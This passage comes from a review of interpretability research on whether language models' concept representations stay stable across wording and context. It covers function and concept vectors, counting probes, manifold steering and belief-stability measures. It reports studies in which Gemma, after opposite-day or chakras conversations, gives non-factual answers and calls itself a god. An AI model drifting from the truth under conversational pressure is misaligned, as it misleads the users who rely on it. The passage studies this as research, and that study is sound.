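IIA = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[the network and the algorithm give the same output under intervention *i*].

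Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm and confirmed that it agreed with the algorithm under every such intervention. When they instead trained a network on the task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. They could still find an alignment by learning a rotation of the activations, which lets a variable correspond to a direction instead of a set of neurons. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies the same measure to language models.

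If the alignment holds across wordings, copying the meaning from a sentence in one wording should have the predicted effect on a sentence in another. The imaginary codes show how this could fail. Suppose the high-level variable is which object is on top, and the later layers answer correctly for all four sentences. The table shows the accuracy for all 16 combinations of base and source when the experimenter copies one activation.

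| Code and copied activation | Base and source in the same word order | Base and source in different word orders | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched, first activation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flipped, first activation | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flipped with an unread third activation, third activation | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the flipped code, the model uses the copied activation, but its effect reverses with the word order. The unread activation is perfectly stable but has no effect, so the prediction holds only when base and source have the same meaning. Overall accuracy is 50% in both cases, so an experimenter has to separate the results by wording to distinguish a code that depends on wording from one the model does not use.

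High accuracy can also be too easy to get. Copying both activations of the flipped code would always transfer the source's meaning, because it would in effect replace the whole sentence. The algorithm therefore needs another variable for something that should stay the same, such as the language of the answer. Dumas and colleagues met this condition when they changed the concept from "lemon" to "book" and the model still answered in Chinese. The translation rule can also make the test too easy, since a sufficiently complicated rule could do the computation that the experimenter wants to attribute to the network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) likewise notes that success is weaker evidence under some kinds of alignment.

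*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the alignment largely held across changes of wording. Interventions still largely succeeded when the source and base prompts used different phrasings, but less often than when the phrasing was the same.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a representation can be stable without being used. It studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", a model usually continues with "dirty", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites.

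The prompts covered seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each relation appeared in open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in total. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

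The researchers ranked every attention head in two ways. The first ranking measures how much a head affects the answer. They corrupted each prompt so that its examples no longer shared a relation, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

effect of head = *P*(dirty | corrupted prompt, head restored) − *P*(dirty | corrupted prompt).

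They averaged this over all relations and formats. The **function vector** for a prompt is the sum of the outputs of the highest-ranked heads, a construction that earlier researchers had introduced.

The second ranking uses RSA and does not depend on the answer. For each head, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They then correlated these similarities with a table that had a 1 wherever two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format, and a 0 elsewhere. They summed the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations to get the **concept vector**.

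Function vectors grouped the prompts by format, while concept vectors grouped them by relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors for prompts in the same type of format were nearly identical, with an average cosine of 0.90. The average for concept vectors was 0.55, so they still carried some information about format. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt. The grouping by format remained when the model had to answer multiple-choice prompts with a word instead of a letter, so the letter answers did not explain it.

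Part of the contrast results from the selection method, because the researchers chose the concept-vector heads for grouping these prompts by relation. It is more surprising that, in all four models, the five heads with the largest effect on the answer and the five with the highest RSA scores had none in common, though both kinds tended to be in similar layers.

But the separation is only partial. The top 100 heads on each ranking had 28 in common in Llama 3.1 8B and 39 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while two random sets of 100 from Llama's 1,024 heads would share only about 10. The top five heads on each ranking did not overlap, but two random sets of five would almost never overlap either, so this shows that the leading heads differ but not that the two roles are separate in the model.

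### Steering with each vector

Opiełka and colleagues then used both kinds of vector to steer the models. They wrote ambiguous prompts that mixed examples of one relation with examples of English-to-French translation. Without steering, the models tended to translate. The researchers added a function vector or concept vector for the other relation to the last token's activations to see whether the models would switch to it.

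In one example, the prompt mixed antonyms with translations, and the last word was "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", a 49% probability and "sweet" a 2% probability. The table shows which token's probability rose most when the researchers added an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
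|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector was slightly stronger when its format matched the prompt. When it came from French prompts, it promoted the beginnings of French antonyms ("dou", as in "doux", gained another 27 points). When it came from multiple-choice prompts, it promoted the bracket that began the multiple-choice answers. The concept vector promoted "sweet" whichever prompts it came from.

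"Salty" is a favourable example, because the researchers chose the strength of the steering and the number of heads using antonym prompts. The general pattern was similar but less tidy. Function vectors gave larger gains when the formats matched but often lost their effect when the formats differed. Concept vectors gave smaller but more consistent gains. In all four models, the next-token probabilities differed less between formats after steering with concept vectors, as measured by KL divergence.

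Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the models represent relations abstractly, but that other components, more tied to format, mostly produce the answers. If so, researchers could use a stability test to find a concept in the model and still be wrong about how the model does the task.

They also checked whether patching within a single format had favoured format-bound heads. For each of the six pairings of different formats, they took a head's output from intact prompts in one format and inserted it into corrupted prompts in the other. In Llama 3.1 70B, between one and four of the five most effective heads were among the original function-vector heads, and none were concept-vector heads. But when the corrupted prompts were multiple-choice, even the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the rankings for those prompts are weak evidence.

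The same control is a problem for the claim that function vectors lack a common code. Copying one head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by as much as 0.23, and three of the five most effective heads were function-vector heads. So some of what these heads carry must work in both formats. Opiełka and colleagues accept that function vectors have effects across formats, but argue that any shared linear code would show up as cosine similarity. However, cosine similarity can miss a shared code when wording dominates the activations, as in the stretched code. Function vectors might likewise combine a shared code for the relation with a larger signal for the format.

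### Good answers without a stable code

If a model can have a stable code for a concept that has little effect, it might also perform well without one. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of the two Llama 3.1 models, found that they did so for the concepts "previous" and "next".

Three tasks tested each concept. One used familiar lists, as in "Monday → Tuesday" or "seven → eight". In the other two, the model saw a jumbled row of letters or words and had to give the item just before or after a star. For verbal concepts such as "antonym", the best attention head had an RSA score of 0.75. For "previous" and "next", no head scored above 0.16. Instead, the representations grouped the prompts by the kind of list or by whether the items were letters or words. Yet the 70-billion-parameter model was right 98% of the time on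 familiar lists and 62% of the time on the jumbled rows.

The researchers connect the missing code with poor generalisation. They showed the larger model an alphabet and gave it puzzles in which "abc" changes to "abd" and the model has to change another string in the same way. Its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% when they shuffled the alphabet slightly and zero when they shuffled it more. A model that applied one concept of "next" to any ordered list should have done better on the shuffled alphabets. However, accuracy was low even with the normal alphabet, so these puzzles may be hard for other reasons.

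The tasks also may not involve a single concept. Finding the day after Monday requires remembering a fixed order, while finding the word after a star requires only locating the star. A system could reasonably treat these as different operations, even though English uses "next" for both. The study also tested only for linear codes, a limitation stated in the paper, so it could have missed a nonlinear one.

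Good performance on familiar tasks is poor evidence of a single stable representation. Someone who requires only that a representation be used might say that the model has the concept of "next" wherever it answers well, while someone who requires it to be both stable and used would credit the model with several narrower abilities.

### A readable count and a wrong answer

A model can also give a wrong answer even when a probe can read the right one from its activations. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B answered correctly.

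Venkatesh trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the count from the last token's activations, using lists of 3 to 15 repeated words. In the three failing models, the probe explained at least 95% of the variation in the count on lists it had not been trained on, even at the layers where the wrong answer became established. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately, at about 85% to 93% of the model's depth. He concludes that the model represents the count correctly and that the MLP then overwrites it.

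The answer depended on the wording. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the original instruction produced 14, two paraphrases produced 8, and two others produced the correct answer, 10. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces also corrected that model's answer, but none of these changes corrected the 1-billion-parameter Llama's. Venkatesh gives conflicting reports on the smallest Qwen. In his main results, commas corrected its answer, but he later writes that no separator did.

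Venkatesh reads this as the difference between having a concept and using it. The count is present in the model, but whether it affects the answer depends on the question's wording. Someone who thinks having a concept requires using it could conclude that the model does not know the count under the original wording, while others could compare the model to a person who knows a name but cannot recall it. That comparison is somewhat plausible for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which gives the right number when the wording changes, but less so for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, which answered 8 whatever the separator.

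But the probe may not have been reading a count that the model could use. Each extra apple made the prompt longer, so a probe could have succeeded by reading the prompt's length. Lists of the same length with different numbers of apples would separate count from length. Venkatesh also converted the activations directly into the number that the model's output step would favour. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, this number was 12 just before the faulty block for every list of 8 to 15 apples. The block therefore replaced a number that was already wrong for nearly all of these lists, at least in the form that the output step reads.

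Disabling the block gives mixed results too. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, setting the block's output to zero left the answer to the ten-apple question at 8. In the 3-billion-parameter model, replacing the block's output with its average from another counting task changed the answer from 14 to 11. That replacement gave the right answer for lists of 8, 9 and 11 apples but not for 10, 12 or 15. The block contributes to the error in the larger model, but disabling it does not reliably produce a correct count.

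Similarly, in the earlier study of concept vectors, the vectors sometimes indicated the correct relation when the model answered wrongly. This case is less puzzling, because a model can recognise that a prompt asks for antonyms and still choose the wrong word.

### Whether concept vectors are really unused

Defenders of stability tests can reply that the model must use concept vectors, since adding one changes its output. In the "salty" example, adding one raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format it came from. In another experiment, Opiełka and colleagues mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations and added an antonym vector taken from English prompts. This made the model more likely to produce the Spanish antonym, so the vector seems to represent "antonym" rather than "English antonym", while the prompt determines the language.

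Concept vectors worked when the relation was already in the prompt and competing with another, but did little when the prompt had no examples. In the 2025 study, the 70-billion-parameter model answered prompts without examples correctly about 58% of the time with a function vector added and 2% of the time with a concept vector added. The study also found that concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect on ambiguous prompts. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors start a task and concept vectors adjust one already under way.

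Patching may not have picked out the concept-vector heads because a corrupted prompt such as "house → cold, eagle → small" contains no consistent relation for a concept vector to strengthen. The result may show only that these heads cannot start a task on their own, not that the model doesn't use them.

Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that work together. If the answer requires two heads, restoring only one of them to a corrupted prompt has no effect, so both score zero. Deleting heads can instead miss backups. If either of two heads is enough, deleting one changes nothing because the other can still produce the answer. Opiełka and colleagues consider whether concept vectors are such a backup, independent of function vectors. But if a single concept-vector head could produce the answer alone, patching should have revealed it, so a backup would have to involve several heads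 acting together.

The heads might also matter for tasks the researchers did not test. All 1,050 prompts asked for the next item in a series of examples, which a component tied to one format can supply. A representation that ignores format would be more useful for recognising that a multiple-choice question and a French word list involve the same relation, or for naming that relation.

Steering is weaker evidence of use than it may appear, because the researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them. The results show that later layers can respond to the amplified signal, but not that they normally rely on it at its usual strength. The researchers could test for such reliance by removing the concept-vector heads as a group and checking whether the model got worse at tasks that cross formats. A drop in performance would establish use, but the absence of one could still mean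 that other heads had compensated.

Other experiments have found representations that are both stable and used. Representations that Dumas and colleagues averaged over languages made Llama 2 name the right concept, and replacing the directions that Dasgupta and colleagues found to be stable across paraphrases changed the next-token probabilities. Requiring use therefore does not rule out concepts in language models, but someone who finds a stable representation must also change it and test the effect. The result may hold only for the contexts tested, since the effect of steering can change during a conversation.

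## The case that concepts are regions that context may move

Some researchers think the positions considered so far are wrong about concepts, and that a model's code for a concept may change with context without this counting against the model. Someone moving house needs to know that a piano is heavy, while someone planning a concert needs to know how it sounds. A model that gave "piano" the same activations in a sentence about moving house and a sentence about a concert would not be using the rest of the sentence to represent the word.

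On this view, a concept is a region of a model's representation space. The region's shape reflects how the concept's values or instances relate to one another, and contexts move its points in regular ways. Manifold invariance allows individual points to move within a concept's set, and the region view also allows the whole set to move. If the region view is right, a researcher who looks for a fixed point or direction will mistake the regular effects of context for instability. But the shapes must be real and the movement predictable, because otherwise any shift would count as normal.

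### Months on a loop and years on a curve

Some concepts have values with an obvious order, such as months, which form a cycle, or years, which form a line. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat such a concept as a set of values with a distance between every pair. They suppose that each value has its own direction in representation space, which changes smoothly with the value. If so, a cycle must appear as a loop, and a stretch of time as a curve with two ends.

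Dates of the year form a bent loop in the output of one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, and colour names form a loop in the order of the colour wheel. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the months form a loop that looks like a circle in two dimensions but also bends up and down in a third. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a winding curve in almost exactly the right order (rank correlation above 0.99). For the months and years, a sparse autoencoder first isolated the relevant part of the activations.

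Bending can be useful to a model. If the straight row of "cold", "warm" and "hot" bends into an arc, a plane can separate "warm" from the other two, so a later layer can detect it in one linear step. More generally, Modell and colleagues explain that a curve that bends through more dimensions lets linear steps compute more functions of the value.

Bending also makes straight-line distance misleading. Suppose the 12 months were evenly spaced on a perfect circle. July is six times as far from January as February is, and distance around the circle reflects this exactly, but the straight line from January to July is only 3.9 times as long as the one to February. A winding curve can distort distance much more, because two years that are far apart in time may lie close together where the curve doubles back.

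Modell and colleagues prove that distance along the curve can be accurate even when cosine similarity isn't. Let φ(*z*) be the representation of the value *z*, rescaled to length 1. Suppose that for nearby values the cosine depends only on the distance *d* between them:

cos(φ(*z*), φ(*z*′)) = *g*(*d*²),

where *g* falls as *d* grows from zero. As in the triplet test, squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2cos, so a small step of size *d* in the concept moves the representation by about √(−2*g*′(0)) × *d*, where *g*′(0) is the slope of *g* at zero. Adding up small steps gives

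length along the curve = √(−2*g*′(0)) × distance in the concept.

Distance along the curve is therefore right at every range as long as cosine similarity is right at short range. For the dates, distance along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them, even though cosine similarity stopped matching for dates that were far apart.

Equally spaced years did not fit the curve, because recent years were further apart on it than early ones. Modell and colleagues got a close fit, with a correlation of 0.99, by measuring time as log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, 1990 to 1999 takes up nearly five times as much of the curve as 1900 to 1909. That is plausible for a model trained on recent text, but the researchers adopted the scale after equal spacing had failed, and for any curve, some spacing of the years will fit. The order of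 the years is stronger evidence than the distances. The distance estimates are also fragile, because one false link between neighbouring points can create a shortcut across the curve, and the researchers say they often have to remove such links by hand.

### Moving along the curve

A curve in the activations might have no effect on what a model does. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire and its academic collaborators tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer. They drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. They did the same with the model's output probabilities, which also form a loop, because a model that answers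 "Friday" gives most of the remaining probability to nearby days.

They then replaced the model's activations with points on a path from one day to another. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. In Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path makes some tokens likely that are not days.

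The first two columns of the table give the correlation, before any steering, between distances in the activations and distances along the curve of normal outputs. The last two measure how far the steered outputs are from that curve, so lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, steering along the curve | Departure, steering in a straight line |
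|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, point out that earlier methods of this kind need labelled averages and an order that the researcher prescribes. Distance along a curve is the sum of the steps between neighbours, so two curves through the same ages in the same order will correlate highly almost whatever the activations look like. The steering result is also partly built into the method. A path from Tuesday to Friday that passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday puts the model in its usual state for each of those days, so its usual answers are to be expected.

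Wurgaft and colleagues ran a reverse test that is less open to this objection. They started from a path along the curve of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the curve in the activations. The paths they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, with an *R*² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. (An *R*² of 1 would mean the paths coincided.) So the curve's shape has some connection with behaviour that the researchers did not build into the test, though the match for ages is loose. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that, for a numerical quantity, steering in a straight line pushed a model's predictions further from the target distribution than steering along the curve did.

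In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long list of words produced by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model's representations of the words took on the layout of the grid. Steering along one dimension of the fitted surface moved the model's predictions up or down the grid with little sideways movement. The words had no such arrangement outside the prompt, so their relative positions must have come from the context.

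None of this yet tests changes of wording. The weekday questions have "Wednesday" as the answer to different sums ("two days after Monday", "three days after Sunday") but use almost the same words. Testing this would require drawing the curve from one phrasing and checking whether the days fall in the same places on it in another phrasing or language.

### Irregular points in the vocabulary

Distances along a curve or surface make sense only if the representations lie on something reasonably smooth. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) argue in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* that token embeddings do not. These are the lists of numbers that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer, when context has had no effect.

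The first test counts how many other tokens lie within distance *r* of a given token. If the tokens were spread evenly along a line, doubling *r* would double the count, and on a flat sheet it would quadruple it. On a *k*-dimensional manifold the count grows roughly as *r* to the power *k*, so plotting the log of the count against log *r* gives a straight line with slope *k*. A significant change of slope close to a token means that the space around the token either is not a smooth manifold or curves very sharply. A second test allows the slope to fall with distance, as it would if the tokens formed a thickened surface, and rejects smoothness only if the slope rises.

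| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Fail the first test | Fail the second test, small distances | Fail the second test, larger distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The failures amount to about one token in a thousand. The tests used a significance level of 0.001, at which chance alone would produce about 50 failures in a vocabulary of 50,000, so the counts mean little unless that level was corrected for the number of tests. The smallest *p*-values are corrected and fall below one in a million for every model, so at least some of the irregularities are real. The estimated dimension also varies greatly from token to token, and this alone shows that the vocabulary as a whole isn't one manifold.

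Robinson and colleagues predict from this that a model's responses to a prompt containing an irregular token will be less stable than its responses to a paraphrase without one. Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or words with several uses. One is "aunder", which occurs in "launder", a word that applies to both clothes and money. A prompt about laundering money might therefore get more variable answers than a paraphrase that avoids the word. Robinson and colleagues leave testing this to future experiments. They prove that irregularities can carry through to the output however long the context is, but the proof covers "generic" transformers, and training may produce one that is not generic.

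The result is limited evidence against the region view. It concerns vocabulary entries, while Modell and colleagues found the months and years inside the network, after isolating them from other features. A vocabulary can contain a loop of seven weekdays even if it is irregular elsewhere, and a region can stay separate from other regions without being smooth. Robinson and colleagues do rule out using distance along a surface as a general measure of how much tokens differ in meaning, because some models have tokens with no near neighbours.

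### How context moves a concept

Besides its claim about shapes, the view holds that movement follows rules. The most direct evidence comes from Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They studied 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from six families (Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and Pythia), none of them tuned to follow instructions. They treat a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which its word occurs.

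To measure movement, they put about 1,000 English words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: *w*.", and into five others that brought out the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge about it. The displacement of a word *w* in the context τ is

φ(*w*, τ) = *r*(*w*, τ) − *r*(*w*, τ₀),

where *r* is the word's representation and τ₀ is the neutral sentence. The displacements of all the words together form a field, like arrows on a wind map.

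The arrows were not parallel, as they would be if context simply added the same vector to every word. The single most important direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation among them. Some of the variation was related to the words' meanings. In the four models that Hu and colleagues report in detail, concrete words, such as names of objects, moved in more similar directions than abstract words, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and deviation from the average direction. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less far, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. These effects are modest, and most of the differences between words remain unexplained.

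A better test of lawfulness is whether anyone can predict a movement in advance. Suppose that in Qwen2.5-7B, context moves "violin" in much the same way as it moves "cello" and "flute". Hu and colleagues then predicted the displacement of "violin" in another model as a weighted average of the displacements of "cello" and "flute" in that model:

predicted φ(*w*) = Σⱼ *s*ⱼ φ(*w*ⱼ) / Σⱼ |*s*ⱼ|.

The sum runs over the 80% of words set aside for fitting, the displacements come from the second model, and the weight *s*ⱼ is the cosine between the displacements of *w* and *w*ⱼ in Qwen. The predictions for Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 2 9B were clearly better than chance for both the size and the direction of the movement. Shuffling the weights removed this advantage. So the pattern of movement is not specific to one model.

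However, each of the five contexts had only one wording. When "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by *w*" moves a word, the cause might be the emotional context or just the particular wording. Testing two paraphrases of each sentence would separate these causes. If the region view is right, a word should move about the same way under both paraphrases.

The flipped code shows that lawful movement is also a weak requirement. In the stretched code, inverting the word order moves both meanings by (0, −6). In the flipped code, it moves "cup on top" by (−2, −6) and "table on top" by (2, −6). The two meanings move differently, but the rule is regular, and anyone who knows the word order can read the meaning. A defender of the region view could therefore say that a model with the flipped code has the concept, provided its later layers take the word order into account. Under Herrmann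 and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, the flipped code would count as two codes. The disagreement matters in practice because a probe normally applies one rule in every context.

### A direction for truth that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found such a reversal in Gemma 3 27B, an open model tuned for conversation, and reported it in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half of them with "yes" as the factual answer. They gave the model each question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations at the answer. They then trained a linear classifier on these activations to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, using questions with no conversation before them.

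They summarised the result with a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻)],

where φ is the classifier's score, *a*ᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question *q*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ⁻ the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other −1.5, the question adds 3.5. A negative margin means that the scores have changed places.

**Opposite day.** In the first test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In one of the two examples that follow, the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the Sun. By the end of this short exchange, the margin on new science questions had turned negative, and a direction for ethical and unethical answers had also reversed. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B.

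The classifier might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, so that it had to find a direction that had the same meaning in both. They used this direction for the remaining tests.

They next replayed two longer conversations to Gemma as if it had produced them, though it had not. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Throughout both, the margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, but it became negative for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). A conversation about consciousness that Gemma did take part in had a similar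 effect.

The model's own answers changed in the same way. The table gives the share that were factual.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not given |
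| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | not given | 0% |

The contrast between general and topical questions is the most informative part of the study. In the flipped code, a change of context reverses the code for everything. Opposite day reversed the first direction in this way, but the two conversations did not reverse the second, which still sorted general facts correctly. The topical answers therefore seem to have crossed a boundary that stayed where it was. The researchers chose the layer partly by how well the classifier handled general questions after these same conversations, which favours finding stability on those questions, but the order of the results was the same at every layer where the classifier worked.

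Fiction had much less effect when the conversation presented it as fiction. After the model wrote a story for a user about a civilisation inside the Sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma shifted the margin somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did.

The activations at "Yes" or "No" come after the answer, so changing them could not show what causes it. For a causal test, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations just before the answer that predicted whether it would be yes. With no earlier conversation, steering Gemma along this direction made it more likely to answer yes. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer no to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, steering worked as it had with no earlier conversation, so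 testing only that case would have wrongly suggested that context does not affect steering.

The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. This may mean that larger models adapt more to context, or only that the smallest one follows long conversations poorly. The study covers few conversations because each needs its own set of questions, and two of the conversations are extreme.

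### Measuring how easily beliefs move

Two studies by overlapping teams at Northeastern University cover many more statements and models, but in less detail. Both use statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, introduce a test called P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). It uses statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some come from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and others contain invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The researchers put 100 of these at the start of a prompt and asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The main score is

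retraction rate = (true statements no longer judged true) / (true statements judged true at first).

Invented names caused more retractions than fiction. For cities, the median retraction rate over 21 models was 0.51 or 0.53 with invented names, depending on how the researchers built the names, and 0.27 with fiction. For word definitions, it was 0.49 or 0.67 with invented names and 0.34 with fiction. A retraction doesn't necessarily mean that the model now classifies the statement as false, because "neither true nor false" also counts. Text full of invented names might well make a model less likely to classify any statement as true.

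The same study reports retraction rates below 0.08 for probes on internal states. This doesn't show that the models' internal beliefs are much steadier than their answers, because the two were tested differently. For the probes, the researchers left the prompts unchanged and relabelled the unreal statements as true when training the classifier. The model was never given the disturbing context, so its activations for the test statements could not change. The low rates show that the boundary between true and untrue statements hardly moves when some training labels change, but they don't show how context affects the activations.

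**Graded belief stability** comes closer to that. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a firm belief should survive alongside everything else the believer doesn't reject. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. For a belief *P*, the measure is

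γ(*P*) = share of the statements *x* that the model does not disbelieve for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*.

A probe on the model's activations for the sentence "Given *x*, *P*." estimates the probability, and *t* is the lowest support that a similar probe assigns to any of the model's beliefs. A score of 1 means that no such statement dislodges the belief.

In 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the typical score was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medicines. A belief's strength alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements tended to be unusually fragile across models, which suggests the remaining variation was not just noise, although the correlations were only about 0.2 to 0.3. The researchers also challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among equally strong beliefs, the less stable ones moved more on average in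 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83%).

That last result is good evidence that the measure captures something about behaviour, but the scores for the three subjects are harder to compare. Because the weakest belief sets *t*, one borderline case can lower *t* for a whole subject and raise its scores. The probe's training labels matter too. In the logic that the researchers use, "Given *x*, *P*" has the same truth value as *P* unless *x* is false, so a perfect probe would call every true belief stable given any true statement. Low scores must therefore come from falsehoods that the model fails to reject, as with Oslo and Sweden, or from the probe's difficulty with the longer sentence.

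### Three readings of a reversed code

When the scores for true and false answers swap during a conversation, the model may have changed its belief or be playing a role, or the direction may never have tracked truth. These explanations have different implications for whether the model has a stable concept of truth, and they lead to different predictions.

If the model has changed its belief, its representation of truth is stable and only its opinion has changed. A person who is talked into believing in chakras has not lost the concept of truth. The stable margin for general questions fits this reading. But a changed belief should outlast the conversation that caused it, at least for a few turns, and spread to whatever follows from it. Instead, when Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth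 with each change of speaker. When they added to the chakras conversation one exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back. The steering result also counts against this reading, because steering towards "yes" should still push the model towards "yes" whatever it has come to believe.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the second reading, that the direction reflects what is true according to the character the model is playing. This reading predicts the swings between speakers and explains why a script by another model has as much effect as a real conversation. It also explains why stories have less effect, since a narrator does not have to share a character's opinions. On this reading, "Do you experience qualia?" may even have become a different question, because "you" now refers to the character. The reading also predicts that the scores will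 return to normal if the user asks the model to drop the role and answer for itself. An actor who plays a flat-earther still knows the shape of the Earth, and the reading similarly suggests that the model's ordinary answer is still present somewhere in the activations.

The third reading is that the direction tracked something that usually accompanies truth, such as the answer that fits the conversation so far. This is almost certainly right about the first direction, which reversed on opposite day even for basic science. Retraining removed that confusion, but the classifier may have learned only that one exception. This reading explains the swings and the replayed scripts as well as role-play does. The two readings make different predictions when a model has to give an answer without pretending to believe it. If a user says "Reply 'No' to every question, whatever the truth", the fitting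 answer changes but no character's opinion does, so the third reading predicts that the scores will follow the instruction and the role-play reading predicts that they will not. Opposite day is the closest test to this so far, but it cannot distinguish the two readings for the second direction, which the researchers trained to ignore it.

The region view best fits the second reading, where context moves statements across the boundary between true and false depending on who is speaking. But the movement is lawful only if a rule can predict which statements will cross. Hu and colleagues could predict how words would move in models that were not used to choose the weights. For truth, Lampinen and colleagues say they have not yet found the mechanism, and the best available rule is a rough one, that statements on the topic of the conversation move and others mostly don't.

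## Which changes of input should leave a concept unchanged

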